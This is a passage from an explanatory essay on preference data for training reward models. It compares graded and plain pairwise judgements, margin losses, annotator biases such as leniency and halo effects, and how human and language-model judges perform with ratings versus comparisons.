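Bürkner gives a formula for how much information the grades retain, compared with observing the felt difference exactly. The table applies this formula to a plain choice and to four grades with thresholds at −1.5, 0 and 1.5 standard deviations of the error.

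| Difference between the options | Plain choice | Four grades |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 84% |
| 1 | 44% | 80% |
| 2 | 13% | 62% |

Grades help most when one response is clearly better, because almost everyone then makes the same choice and the choices alone give little information about the size of the gap. Bürkner finds that, under reasonable assumptions, the typical pair retains over 85% of the information with ten grades. This percentage rises much more slowly as grades are added if the thresholds are lopsided, as they are when one statement is far more desirable than the other.

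Adding more grades still can't supply a zero point. In Bürkner's formula, a graded comparison retains a share of the information that the exact difference would provide. Ten grades retain 85%, but the exact difference provides no information about a prompt offset, so the grades provide none either. For example, "much better" can describe an excellent response compared with a good one, or a harmless response compared with a dangerous one.

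Grades could help fix the unit. Suppose two annotators each choose one response over another 88% of the time. The first has a utility difference of 2 and s = 1, and the second has a difference of 10 and s = 5. If both say "much better" when the difference they feel exceeds 3, the first will say it 27% of the time and the second 80%. The grades would then distinguish a strong preference from a consistent one. But if the second annotator reserves "much better" for differences above 15, both will say it 27% of the time. Grades therefore fix the unit only if people mean the same thing by them. Ratings are hard to compare because they depend on the same assumption.

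In reward modelling, developers can use grades by asking for a larger gap when the preference is stronger:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m).

The margin m might be 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better". A prompt offset still cancels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* compared Bradley–Terry models with and without a margin on role-playing conversations. The margin raised the average score over four measures from 63.5 to 64.2, and from 66.3 to 67.9 when the training data also included general conversations. Models trained with quality labels scored higher, at 65.4 and 70.2 respectively, but they were a different kind of reward model.

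Others use grades to filter the data. Song and colleagues train on HelpSteer3-Preference, whose labels range from "slightly better" to "much better", and discard the weakest preferences. This filter and a length limit reduce the dataset from more than 40,000 examples to about 21,000. The remaining labels are probably more reliable, but they no longer indicate which responses people find nearly equal.

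### The biases that comparisons avoid

Test designers had good reasons to prefer comparisons to ratings. Bürkner lists three well-known biases in ratings: agreeing with statements regardless of their content, using mostly the ends or the middle of the scale, and rating too leniently. Xiao and colleagues add the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises the ratings of separate qualities. In hiring, the main concern is applicants faking their answers.

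According to Xiao and colleagues, many studies, including Bartram (2007), have found forced choice effective against faking. Bürkner cites a meta-analysis by Cao and Drasgow (2019) showing that faking can inflate scores less in forced-choice tests than in ratings if the comparisons are designed to resist it. Bürkner adds that score inflation may not capture everything that matters about faking.

This advantage mostly doesn't carry over to preference data, because annotators judge a chatbot's responses and usually gain nothing by inflating the ratings. Annotators still differ in leniency, however. If a strict annotator rates the responses to prompt A one point too low and a generous annotator rates those to prompt B one point too high, comparisons between the two sets will be off by two points.

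| Response | Deserved rating | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|
| A, first | 4 | 3 |
| A, second | 3 | 2 |
| B, first | 3 | 4 |
| B, second | 2 | 3 |

The order within each prompt is still correct, but the responses to B now look better overall. If developers assign annotators to prompts at random, such errors mostly average out as the reward model learns from many prompts. But if strict experts rate all the code and generous volunteers rate all the poems, the model will learn to give poems higher rewards. To correct for this, developers would need every annotator to rate some responses to both kinds of prompt.

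Comparisons remove only the biases that affect both responses equally. A confident tone can create a halo effect that helps a response win a comparison, just as it can raise the response's rating. Annotators who favour long responses will show that preference in both formats.

### Human and model judges of text

For human judges of text, the evidence mostly favours comparisons over direct ratings. Licht and colleagues cite several studies in which comparisons gave more robust rankings. In one, Carlson and Montgomery (2017) found that scores based on trained online workers' comparisons were more reliable than experts' direct ratings.

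Language models that judge text also have trouble with rating scales. When Licht and colleagues had five models score texts from 1 to 9, the scores clustered on a few numbers. Llama-3.3-70B gave most of the campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8. The models also differed in how they used the scale. When they rated the fear of immigration expressed in survey answers, agreement between Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B was only 0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

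These scores become much more useful when researchers average all the numbers the model could give, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most probable one. If a model gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the score is 7.4. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, using only the most probable number lowered performance by 8.7 to 17.5%, mainly because it produced many ties.

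Licht and colleagues compared these weighted scores with Bradley–Terry scores fitted to each model's own pairwise judgements. They evaluated both against a Bradley–Terry scale fitted to human comparisons. The results below are for Qwen-2.5-72B, which was given five examples of each task.

| Quality judged | Rank correlation, pairs | Rank correlation, single scores | Typical error, pairs | Typical error, single scores |
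|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Negativity of advertisements | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Grandstanding | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Across five models and three tasks, single scores ranked the texts better than pairwise comparisons in 12 of 15 cases and tied in two. Licht and colleagues conclude that the advantage comparisons have with human judges doesn't extend to prompted language models. This holds for rankings, but single scores had larger errors in 12 of the 15 cases, so they were worse at showing how far apart two texts are. The reference scale may have favoured the pairwise method here, because both came from Bradley–Terry models. Landesberg's results on choosing between chatbot responses were also mixed, with direct comparison ahead in one test and behind in a stricter one.

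The answer changes again when researchers train a model instead of prompting it. Licht and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a much smaller model, with the usual reward-model loss on 2,000 human comparisons per task. Its rank correlations were 0.89, 0.89 and 0.73, about as good as the best prompted model's on the first two tasks and better on the third, grandstanding. The same model needed more data when trained to predict single scores derived from the human comparisons. Comparisons can therefore be an efficient way to train a model that scores texts one at a time. In these datasets, the scores had a common zero point because the comparisons linked all the texts.
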